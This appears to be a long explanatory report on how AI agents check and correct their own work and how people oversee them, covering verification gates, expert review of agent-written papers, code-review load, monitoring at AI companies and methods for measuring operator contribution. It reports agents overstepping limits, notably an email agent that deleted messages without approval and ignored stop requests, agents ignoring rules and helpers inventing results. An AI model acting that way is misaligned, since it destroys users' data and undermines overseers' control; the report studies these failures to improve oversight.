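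According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, existing deep-research benchmarks test whether a source supports a claim but don't verify that the cited web address exists. These two errors need different repairs. A missing page may have moved, so the agent can look for a new address, but if a real page doesn't support the claim, the agent has to change the claim or find other evidence.

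### Where the error enters the report

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One may summarise a page, another may combine the summaries, and an orchestrator, which coordinates the others, may assemble the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. The paper examined three open systems and traced unsupported claims in their reports to individual agents.

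The system with the smallest model made up content at every stage. In the two systems with stronger models, most failures were citation errors by the orchestrator. For example, an agent might correctly note that a drug trial had 300 participants, but the orchestrator might then cite the wrong paper for it. Checking the agent's notes against its sources would not catch this error, because the notes are accurate.

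The gate therefore has to check the final wording and citation. An earlier check can still keep the writing agent from building an argument on a false claim, but passing it is weak evidence that the finished text will pass. Proof-or-Stop's gate likewise accepts only test results for the current code.

A model's writing still needs to be checked even if the model was given sources first. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The tools have probably improved since then, but in April 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk remains, in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of them.

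These studies show where research agents make mistakes, but they mostly evaluate existing reports. They don't establish how much a mandatory gate would improve the reports or how many good claims it would wrongly remove. CRITIC's comparison with and without tools is closer to the experiment needed. To measure both effects in a modern agent, researchers would run the same tasks with and without the gate, then have people check a sample of the claims it passed and the claims it withheld.

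### Rereading a permission before acting

An agent may also act on a fact that has changed since it last looked. Suppose an agent receives permission at 10 am to send files to a partner company until noon. At 11 am the partner loses its access. At 11:30 the agent checks its memory, finds that the permission runs until noon, and sends the files.

The agent's memory contains an accurate copy of an old record, so rereading that memory can't expose the error. A source-first gate would check the current permission record just before sending and block the action because the partner no longer has access. An agent about to pay an invoice, delete a backup or book a patient into a free appointment likewise needs to reread the record that determines whether the action is allowed.

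The example comes from *The Clock Said Valid. The World Said Otherwise*, a post on a developer's blog called Self-Correcting Systems. The developer built one gate that checks only a permission's expiry time and another that rereads the permission itself. The second gate handled all seven test scenarios correctly, but the developer wrote both the scenarios and the simulated permission record. The developer says the result isn't evidence that the gate would work on a real system. The posts are useful mainly for showing how such a gate could fail.

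Reading the source first can fail to catch an error, most obviously when the agent wrote the source itself. *The Gate Was Reading the Memory's Own Lie*, a post from Self-Correcting Systems, describes a developer's test of a gate that decided whether an action was safe by reading labels stored in the agent's memory. Three memories concerned a wire transfer, the distribution of secret access keys, and the export of personal data, but their labels described them as ordinary facts. The gate let all three actions through. A second gate, which classified the requested operation and ignored the labels, refused all three. But it was less precise in a separate set of five correctly labelled scenarios, where it asked for verification in two that it should have blocked.

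Keeping the record out of the agent's reach isn't enough if the agent can choose which record the gate opens. It might pick an old copy that still grants access, perhaps just because that copy turned up first in a search. Whoever issues the permission should therefore choose the record. A commenter on the first post suggested storing the record's address inside the permission, with a digital signature the agent can't forge, so that the gate always opens the record the issuer named.

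The commenter then noticed that a signature doesn't show whether a record is current. Somebody could present the 10 am record at 11:30, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the issuer can number each version and the gate can reject any version older than the latest it has received. The permission should also include the version number at the time of issue, so a gate that has just started has a minimum to compare with.

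The permission may still change in the short time between reading the record and sending the files. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The safest solution is usually for the system that stores the files to check the permission and release them in a single operation, so that the permission cannot change in between.

Someone who needs a claim to pass can often find a source that looks close enough. Feldman's defence shows this same problem in a case that didn't involve computer permission records. After the co-defendant's lawyer pointed out that *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* didn't exist, Feldman gave the judge a screenshot of search results that included a real case with nearly the same name, and argued that this proved the citation was genuine. But the real case had a different volume and page number and concerned a different law.

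A research agent can still search widely, but people should set a rule in advance for which source it must use to check a claim or action. For a quotation from a judge, that source might be the court's published opinion. For the revenue figure in a quarterly report, it would be the ledger. An agent that had mistaken the bookings table for the revenue table could then no longer confirm its figure by rereading the bookings table.

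### Errors that pass the gate

A genuine primary source can be wrong. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and included made-up excerpts of legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft it. If an agent had quoted those excerpts and cited the order, the gate would have found the exact words in a real court document and passed them.

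The gate could catch this particular error if it used the legislation, not the order, as the primary source for what the law says. It would then have to trace each citation back to the document that settles the point, and in many fields no such document exists. For example, a scientific paper may be the primary source for an experiment whose measurements were wrong, and rereading the paper won't reveal that.

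Sources also go out of date. A higher court may overturn a decision while the text of the original opinion stays the same, so a gate for legal claims also has to check later rulings. For scientific papers, the equivalent check is for corrections and retractions.

An accurate quotation can also lead to a false conclusion. Under the California statute in Noland's case, "a party shall not" ask again for summary judgment on issues the court has already rejected, unless there are new facts or a change in the law. Noland's lawyer argued that the trial judge therefore had no power to consider the second request. A reviewer who compared only the quotation with that conclusion might accept it.

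But the California Supreme Court had rejected this reading in 2005, in *Le Francois v. Goel*. It held that the statute limits what the parties can ask for, not a judge's power to reconsider earlier rulings. If a draft leaves out such a decision, a check of the draft's citations can't catch the omission. To find the decision, the agent has to search separately for evidence against its conclusion. Even if that search finds nothing, a contrary source may still exist.

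The fifth step, judging whether the source supports the claim, is the hardest to do without a language model. A program can open a page and search for a quotation, but a language model usually has to decide whether a paraphrase is fair. *ReportBench*, for example, uses an agent-based system to compare statements with their sources. A model that misread a passage when writing a claim may repeat the error when checking it.

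A judge that shares the agent's misreadings can let through many more unsupported claims. Suppose an agent drafts 100 claims, of which 78 have support and 22 don't. If the judge accepts a fifth of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a tenth of the supported ones, about 75 claims pass, of which about 6% are unsupported. If the judge shares many of the agent's misreadings and accepts 60% of the unsupported claims instead, nearly 16% of the claims that pass are unsupported. In both cases, the judge also rejects about eight supported claims.

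A developer can reduce the dependence on the model by requiring an exact quotation for each important claim and having an ordinary program confirm that the words appear in the source. A person then only has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, which is quick because the two are side by side. The program would have exposed the *Schimmel* quotation immediately, but not the argument about the statute, which used real words from the right source.

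## People as the last check: research agents and an email agent

A program can detect a made-up quotation, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether a research paper answers its question, and only the owner of an inbox knows which emails matter. The last check on such work is usually a person, who may be busy or may look too late.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

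One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled separately by adjusting the model's parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, and it had to use something specific to this kind of model.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), web access, rented GPUs and $3,000 to spend on the model. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in three times, to patch an OpenClaw bug that kept crashing the sessions, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. They gave the agents no help with the research questions.

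The agents corrected many technical errors themselves. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. When a repeat of an experiment seemed to overturn the same agent's main result, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases where a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

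The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the one on the alarm scored 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on traits, objected that the agent had no principled reason for choosing its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The agent had trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a higher count might show only that the model had picked up some vocabulary. The agent also conceded that its method for controlling traits was no better than an existing one in a fair comparison, so Africa couldn't see what problem the method solved.

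In the other paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent then proposed a general-purpose alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen judged much the same as published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 at telling harmful changes in the data from harmless ones when the changes were artificial, but 0.60 when they were real. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

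The agents had competently carried out poor plans, so no crash or failed test would have exposed these errors.

### The warnings the agents received

Each agent could also send its draft to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews identified many of the faults the experts later found.

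| Criticism from the original authors | Matching point in the agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Scoring a trait by its typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of verbosity |
| A few failed signals can't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish this |
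| The alarm repeats published methods | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |
| The agent wrote its own version of a rival method although the code was public | Beating that version is weaker evidence than beating the released code |

The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the rest of the project defending a negative result through ten rounds of review, each ending in "weak reject". It had plenty of time and money left to start again with a new subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but it did not.

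The problem arose partly because the reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviews were also milder than the experts' verdicts. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports although the other reviewers disagreed.

The reviewing subagent may be less perceptive than it appears from the table. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether it can recognise good research would require giving it good papers to review. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to abandon the project, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

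In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early, so they added a gate that blocked writing for the first 48 hours. But a subagent could waive the gate by rating the exploration as sufficient. The agent studying traits had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours.

They then repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the harness passed the review back. Like the Claude agent, it ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new, and its reviewer rejected the drafts. It did find a data set with real changes, which the Claude agent had mostly worked without. It also spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, while both Claude agents finished with more than half of theirs unspent.

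The rerun makes it less likely that one model or one harness caused the failures, though it covered only one question. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research, so these results may be a poor guide to the best models now available.

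### How often people step in at AI companies

AI companies have much more data on how their own researchers use agents, but they publish only summaries. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet over the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

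The hours estimate how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the chart leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A researcher's involvement doesn't necessarily mean that the agent needed help. The researcher may have stepped in to correct an error, to add a fact the agent lacked, or because they had changed the plan, and the figure combines all three. It does show that success on longer tasks often includes some work by a person, which can't be seen from a success rate alone.

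Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share is 26%, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The term comes from the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages.

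A task can therefore count as led by Claude even if the supervisor caught a serious error halfway through. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

Both figures are self-reported, and neither company has released the records an outsider would need to check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. This fits the supervised "leads" level fairly well. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,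 conceded in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check.

### An instruction to wait that disappeared

Supervision can also fail because the agent loses the instruction to defer to its supervisor. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in posts on X. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

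Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting emails without asking. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and stop it there.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation grows too long, the harness has a model summarise the older part and continues from the summary. Yue said the summary left out her instruction, which was a sentence or two among a great many emails. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her posts and screenshots, not on a complete trajectory. Kirgis and colleagues similarly saw their research agents acknowledge explicit rules early on and later ignore them, and attributed this partly to compaction.

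An instruction in the conversation affects the agent only if the model reads it and follows it. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a particular instruction, the chance that it is still there after ten compactions is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A short trial may not trigger any compactions, which would explain why the problem did not appear in the test inbox.

A rule in the harness doesn't depend on the model's memory. For the inbox, it could work like this:

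1. The agent asks to delete a list of emails.
2. The harness holds the request and shows the list to the operator.
3. The operator approves some or all of it, and the harness records which emails the approval covers.
4. The harness deletes those emails and refuses any other deletion.

If the agent fails to ask, the harness still stops at step 2, and the deletion fails even if the agent acts as if it has permission. A simpler option is to give the agent an email account that can read and label messages but can't delete them. The stop command should likewise be a control that ends the process, because a message saying "stop" is just more text for the model to interpret.

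The harness has to control every way the agent can take the action. If the agent can also write and run its own program to delete emails, it may bypass the approval step without intending to. The rule also only guarantees that the list reaches the operator. An operator who approves 300 deletions without reading them satisfies the rule but gets almost no protection from it.

### How much a person can check

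Engineers met this problem in factories and aircraft long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who rarely do the work by hand also lose the skill they need in an emergency.

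She saw a further difficulty when a computer makes decisions faster or better than a person can. The operator can't follow each decision in time, so they can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. Someone reviewing an agent's code or research is often in this position. Unlike a pilot, they can usually stop and spend an hour checking, but they tend not to have enough hours for everything they need to check.

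*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally read before they go in, rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its early 2025 level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

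The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If both comparisons start from the same point, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310. That is more than twice as many reviewed, but the number nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The company coped by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. So far this hasn't led to an obvious collapse in quality. The number of changes that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the number of changes overall. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and fewer people were checking for problems.

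Other evidence broadly agrees. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that AI had visibly helped to write, although this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't account for all of the difference.

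*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Their changes arguably need more scrutiny, since they are less likely to know what a change could break.

AI reviewers take over some of the reading but add comments that also need to be read. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether the AI's comments on a pull request were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of growing review volume. According to the paper, the tools shouldn't be blamed for this problem, since its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

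At the largest scale, people review only a tiny sample of what agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Having a person check one flagged transcript in 2,000 can still help if the software selects the right ones, but people will probably never see an error that the software classifies as ordinary.

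Pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Goals and standards that only people have

One could object that none of this is a failure of self-correction. People have to tell an agent what they want, and they often don't know exactly until they see a draft. On this view, an operator who steps in is setting the goal, which the agent can't reasonably be expected to do alone.

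Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the growth of Claude's role to an employee's career. A new employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, a more experienced one receives a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. A test can show whether a fault has been fixed, but not whether the team picked the right problem. OpenAI likewise reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what its agents write.

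One of the rejected papers is an example. Africa commented in passing that it missed the point of his own paper, which was partly to create a space of traits that researchers could search when designing a model's personality. The agent's instructions were to find a way to shift traits, provide evidence on whether the traits were independent, and test their effects on other behaviour. They didn't spell out the larger purpose. An agent can't check its work against a standard that nobody has given it, and ten more rounds of AI review wouldn't have revealed this one.

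But the objection doesn't cover everything that operators do. Both agents wrote papers that exceeded the nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected them without review. The limit was in the agents' instructions, and a script can count pages. Yue's agent had also received its standard in plain words. In these cases a person had already supplied the goal, but the system still depended on a person to notice that the agent had missed it.

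Suppose the operator of the agent writing the quarterly report sends it three messages. In the first, the operator points out that the revenue figure doesn't match the ledger, which a script could have caught. In the second, the operator asks it to leave out refunds. Nobody had mentioned this rule before, so a person had to supply it, but it can be applied automatically from then on. In the third, the operator asks for a more cautious tone because the company has just lost a large customer. That request depends on a judgement about this quarter, and someone will have to make a different one next quarter in light of new events.

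### Turning a correction into a check

The rule about refunds shows how a correction can move inside the system. The operator, or a developer working with the operator, can do it in four steps:

1. **Record the correction.** Save the faulty draft, the corrected version, and the reason for the change. "Fixed revenue" isn't enough, because nobody will be able to tell later what was wrong with it.
2. **State the rule and its scope.** Revenue in the quarterly report must equal sales minus refunds. The tax report may follow different rules, so the scope matters.
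3. **Turn the rule into a check.** A script takes sales and refunds from the ledger, works out the figure and compares it with the draft. If they differ, the harness sends the agent both numbers and holds the report back.
4. **Test the check on old cases.** It should reject the faulty draft that prompted it and pass earlier reports that were right.

Step 4 is easy to skip because the check seems obviously correct. If the script subtracted refunds again in months when the ledger had already removed them, it would still reject the faulty draft, but it would also reject good reports.

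A few old cases don't prove much, though. If the check passes 12 good reports out of 12, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/12)). The developer should therefore keep recording false alarms once the check is in use. Old cases also can't reveal a kind of error that has never happened.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a broader framework along these lines for professional work. It stores each human correction as a reusable record of the organisation's preferences and keeps that record within the organisation. The agent gains authority one skill at a time, once it has shown competence at that skill and a person has authorised the change. For example, an agent might be free to archive newsletters but still need approval to delete anything. The framework also covers how to detect when an agent's authority should be withdrawn.

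This is a sensible way to decide how much supervision an agent needs, and it doesn't assume that an agent competent at one task is competent at all of them. The paper contributes a conceptual framework and the machinery for moving an agent between levels of autonomy, but whether a stored correction changes what the agent does next is an empirical question.

*TellOnce* (2026) tested this with coding agents. The system looks for corrections in a user's feedback and turns them into rules, each with a scope, such as one project. When the agent later works within a rule's scope, the system checks the result and has the agent try again if it broke the rule. The researchers compared this with several ways of simply telling the agent the rules.

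| How the agent received past corrections | Share of applicable preferences it satisfied |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Through Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| As text, relevant rules only | 54.0% |
| As text, all rules | 55.0% |
| As checks on its work | 70.1% |

Giving the agents only the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. The agents sometimes acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then failed to apply it. Other times they treated the rule as less important than finishing the immediate task. Unlike the agent Yue describes, these agents hadn't lost their instructions, yet they still broke nearly half of the rules. Restoring an instruction after every compaction would therefore fix only part of the problem.

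The checks added 15 percentage points over the same kind of rules in text, a substantial gain for a user tired of repeating the same correction. But they left about 30% of the preferences unsatisfied. The operator can stop watching for a particular error only if the check for it is reliable, and an average over many rules doesn't show which checks are reliable.

### When the agent writes its own lessons

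After Yue stopped her agent, it admitted breaking her instruction and, according to screenshots she posted, wrote a rule into its own memory file that it must show her a plan and get her approval before acting. The lesson was right, but the rule was just more text that a model would have to read and follow, and nothing in the harness had changed to prevent another deletion.

An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from failed runs. After their trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness to prevent the failures they had seen. Although it had the full log and the results of the failed runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out without addressing the underlying problems. The original authors criticised similar faults in the research papers, where the agents had drawn large conclusions from small experiments.

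Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. Notes didn't help the agents in *LongPuzzleBench* either. If an agent misunderstands why it failed, saving its explanation makes the misunderstanding last longer.

An agent can learn a true lesson but apply it too broadly or too narrowly. From Yue's messages, it might conclude that it must never delete an email, which would make it useless for clearing an inbox. Or it might conclude that it needs approval only for that inbox, and then empty another without asking. Old cases can expose both errors if they include deletions the operator approved and deletions the operator refused.

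An agent can reasonably draft the rule and even the code for the check. But, as with tests, it shouldn't choose the old cases or be able to edit them. A person can keep a fixed set of these cases, with the right decision recorded for each, and have the harness reject any new rule that gets them wrong. The operator then has to read only the rules that pass.

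## How to test whether a system corrects itself

A developer who has turned an operator's corrections into checks still has to find out whether the agent can manage without the operator. To test whether the quarterly report agent can be left unattended, its developer could log what the operator does, run the same tasks without the operator, plant errors, and audit the finished reports for remaining errors. The figures for this agent are hypothetical, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 already use parts of this design.

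### Keeping an intervention log

An operator can steer a run without pointing out an error, so the log should include anything a person does that changes the agent's next step or determines which work is kept.

| Intervention | Example | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halts the agent as it opens last year's ledger | Detection |
| Hinting | Asks whether the revenue figure leaves out refunds | Detection and the location |
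| Restarting | Discards a stuck run and begins again | The decision that the run has failed |
| Choosing the best run | Picks one of three finished reports | The final check |
| Editing the harness | Adds a refund check after a bad report | Detection and part of the repair |

The log should also record when the operator asks "Are you sure?", because the operator's choice of when to ask signals which drafts are likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, and the operator asks about 15 of those and one correct draft. A draft the operator asks about then has a 94% chance of being wrong (15 in 16), compared with 20% for all drafts. To test what the agent can do without that signal, the harness has to ask about every draft or a random sample.

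Deciding which messages count as corrections takes some judgement. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a "correction ledger" for research that people do with AI. The ledger counts messages that changed the next technical move, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting it, and counts changes of language or format separately. It also counts corrections the AI made to the person. The researchers report the total both with and without borderline messages. They don't calculate an overall "AI share", because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code have no common unit.

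*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses measures that a program can calculate. It defines an intervention as an unbroken series of steps in which the person takes the actions. It compares the number of human steps with the number of agent steps, records how far into the run the human steps came, and calculates a handback rate, which is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. A low handback rate suggests that the operator tends to finish the job. But a hint isn't an action under this definition, so these measures would miss an operator typing "check the refunds". The report agent's log needs both kinds of measure.

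A log can also show that a project was autonomous at one stage and not at another. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports its human interventions by stage. The agent produced its theorems with no human input after the first prompt. People then chose which theorems to keep and checked that the formal versions in Lean expressed the intended claims. The researchers also had the idea of searching for a counterexample. The agent found a 128-bit example by itself, and the researchers kept asking for smaller ones until it found a ten-bit example.

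### What a low intervention rate can mean

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses such logs on a large scale. It measures the share of Claude Code turns in which a user interrupts Claude while it is working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. New users let Claude act without requiring approval for each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

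Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A new user who refuses a proposed action doesn't need to interrupt it later, so a log that recorded only interruptions would make new users look less involved than they are. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions no matter how closely they watched.

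An interruption rate of 9% can't be read as an error rate, or even as a rate of corrections, because users interrupted for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Claude assigned these labels, and privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations to check them.

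Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is a good sign that the agent improved. Fewer interventions alone would be much weaker evidence, since people also intervene less when they stop paying attention.

If a set of runs contains *E* errors and the operator notices and acts on a share *q* of them, the log will contain about *Eq* interventions. Five interventions in 100 reports could mean that there were 5 errors and the operator caught all of them, or that there were 50 and the operator caught one in ten.

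An audit of the reports in which the operator didn't intervene can show whether they were correct or the operator missed errors. Suppose the operator intervened once in each of 5 reports and left the other 95 alone. The developer picks 20 of the 95 at random, and an accountant finds an error in 4. That suggests errors in about 19 of the 95, although the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 reports to 41. Even at the low end, the operator missed errors in as many reports as they intervened in.

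### Running the same tasks without the operator

The removal test measures the operator's contribution directly. For the report agent, it could work like this:

1. The developer collects 100 reporting tasks and writes down everything the agent needs to know for each, including the rule about refunds.
2. The agent does each task twice, from a clean copy of the files. One run has an active operator and the other a silent one. A random draw assigns two operators to the two runs, so nobody sees the same task twice.
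3. Both runs get the same computing budget, since an operator's messages can otherwise buy the agent extra attempts. Nobody edits the harness until the test is over.
4. An accountant checks the finished reports without knowing which runs had help. Neither the agent nor the operators see this check.

The silent operator still watches and records when and why they would have stepped in. These notes matter because an active operator may step in just as the agent is about to fix an error, and will then get credit for the repair.

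Suppose the accountant reports these results:

| | Silent run correct | Silent run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Active run correct | 66 | 18 |
| Active run wrong | 4 | 12 |

The agent succeeds on 84% of tasks with an active operator and 70% with a silent one. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the 22 tasks on which the two runs disagree. If *b* tasks succeed only with the operator, *c* succeed only without, and there are *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is

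√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error here is 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 23 points. The operator clearly helps, but the test doesn't show whether they help a little or a lot. If the developer had used 200 different tasks, 100 for each kind of operator, the same success rates would have given a wider interval, from 2.5 to 25.5 points.

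Eighteen reports failed without the operator's input and succeeded with it, and 4 did the opposite. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with no operator involved. Running every task a second time with the operator silent would show how often that happens.

A measured difference of zero doesn't prove that the operator contributes nothing. If both kinds of run had succeeded on 84 tasks, again disagreeing on 22, the interval would run from −9 to +9 points, so the operator might still be adding 9. To claim that the agent needs no operator, the developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Ruling out a contribution of more than 3 points would take about 940 tasks, if the runs disagreed at the same rate and the measured difference was again zero.

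The nearest existing experiment is *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 397 tasks ranging from customer service and coding to research and bargaining. *HAS-Bench* tested five agents on these tasks alone, then with another language model playing a human partner. The partner raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the benefit varied widely. GPT-4.1 went from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, gained nothing overall.

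Wu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate", the share of tasks an agent failed alone that it then solved with the partner. GPT-4.1 failed 70 of the 115 coding tasks alone and solved 24 of those with the partner, a rescue rate of 34.3%. Its total rose only from 45 to 60, so it must have failed 9 tasks that it had solved alone. When the simulated partner volunteered information at a fixed point instead of mostly waiting for questions, GPT-4.1 solved 27 more coding and research tasks but failed 13 that it had previously solved.

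These results overstate how much the partner helped correct errors, because Wu and colleagues built 221 of the 397 tasks around information the agent lacked or a constraint nobody had mentioned to it. An agent without a partner often had no way to find these out. The report agent should therefore get all the rules in writing before either run. The models are also old, and each did every task only once per condition. GPT-4.1 served as an agent, the simulated partner and the judge.

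### Who checks the outcome

An accountant may not have time to check 200 reports, so the developer might have a language model do it. But the model may make different mistakes on the two sets of reports. Suppose it passes every correct report, but also passes 10% of the wrong reports from active runs and 30% of those from silent runs, perhaps because the uncorrected errors are harder to spot. The scores would then be 85.6% and 79%, a difference of 6.6 points when the real difference is 14.

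*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities. For example, the accountant could check a random one in five reports from each set. Each judge error found in the sample would then represent about five in the whole set, and the developer could correct the two scores separately. The method has not yet been tested on real agents and live judges, which the paper names as its next step.

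### When removing the operator is unsafe

The operator has to stay silent while errors happen, so this test is acceptable only if the errors can't hurt anyone. The report agent can work on a copy of the ledger and save its reports to a test folder. An agent that pays suppliers needs a simulated bank.

On 35 tasks where the agent needed permission for a protected action, Wu and colleagues found that the share with no unauthorised action was, on average, 26.9 percentage points higher when the simulated partner took part than when the agent worked alone. In one example, the agent working alone changed a customer's flight without asking for approval and booked the wrong cabin class.

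Irreversible actions can add up even if they are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 50 actions in each of 100 silent runs would take about 40 irreversible actions with nobody intervening.

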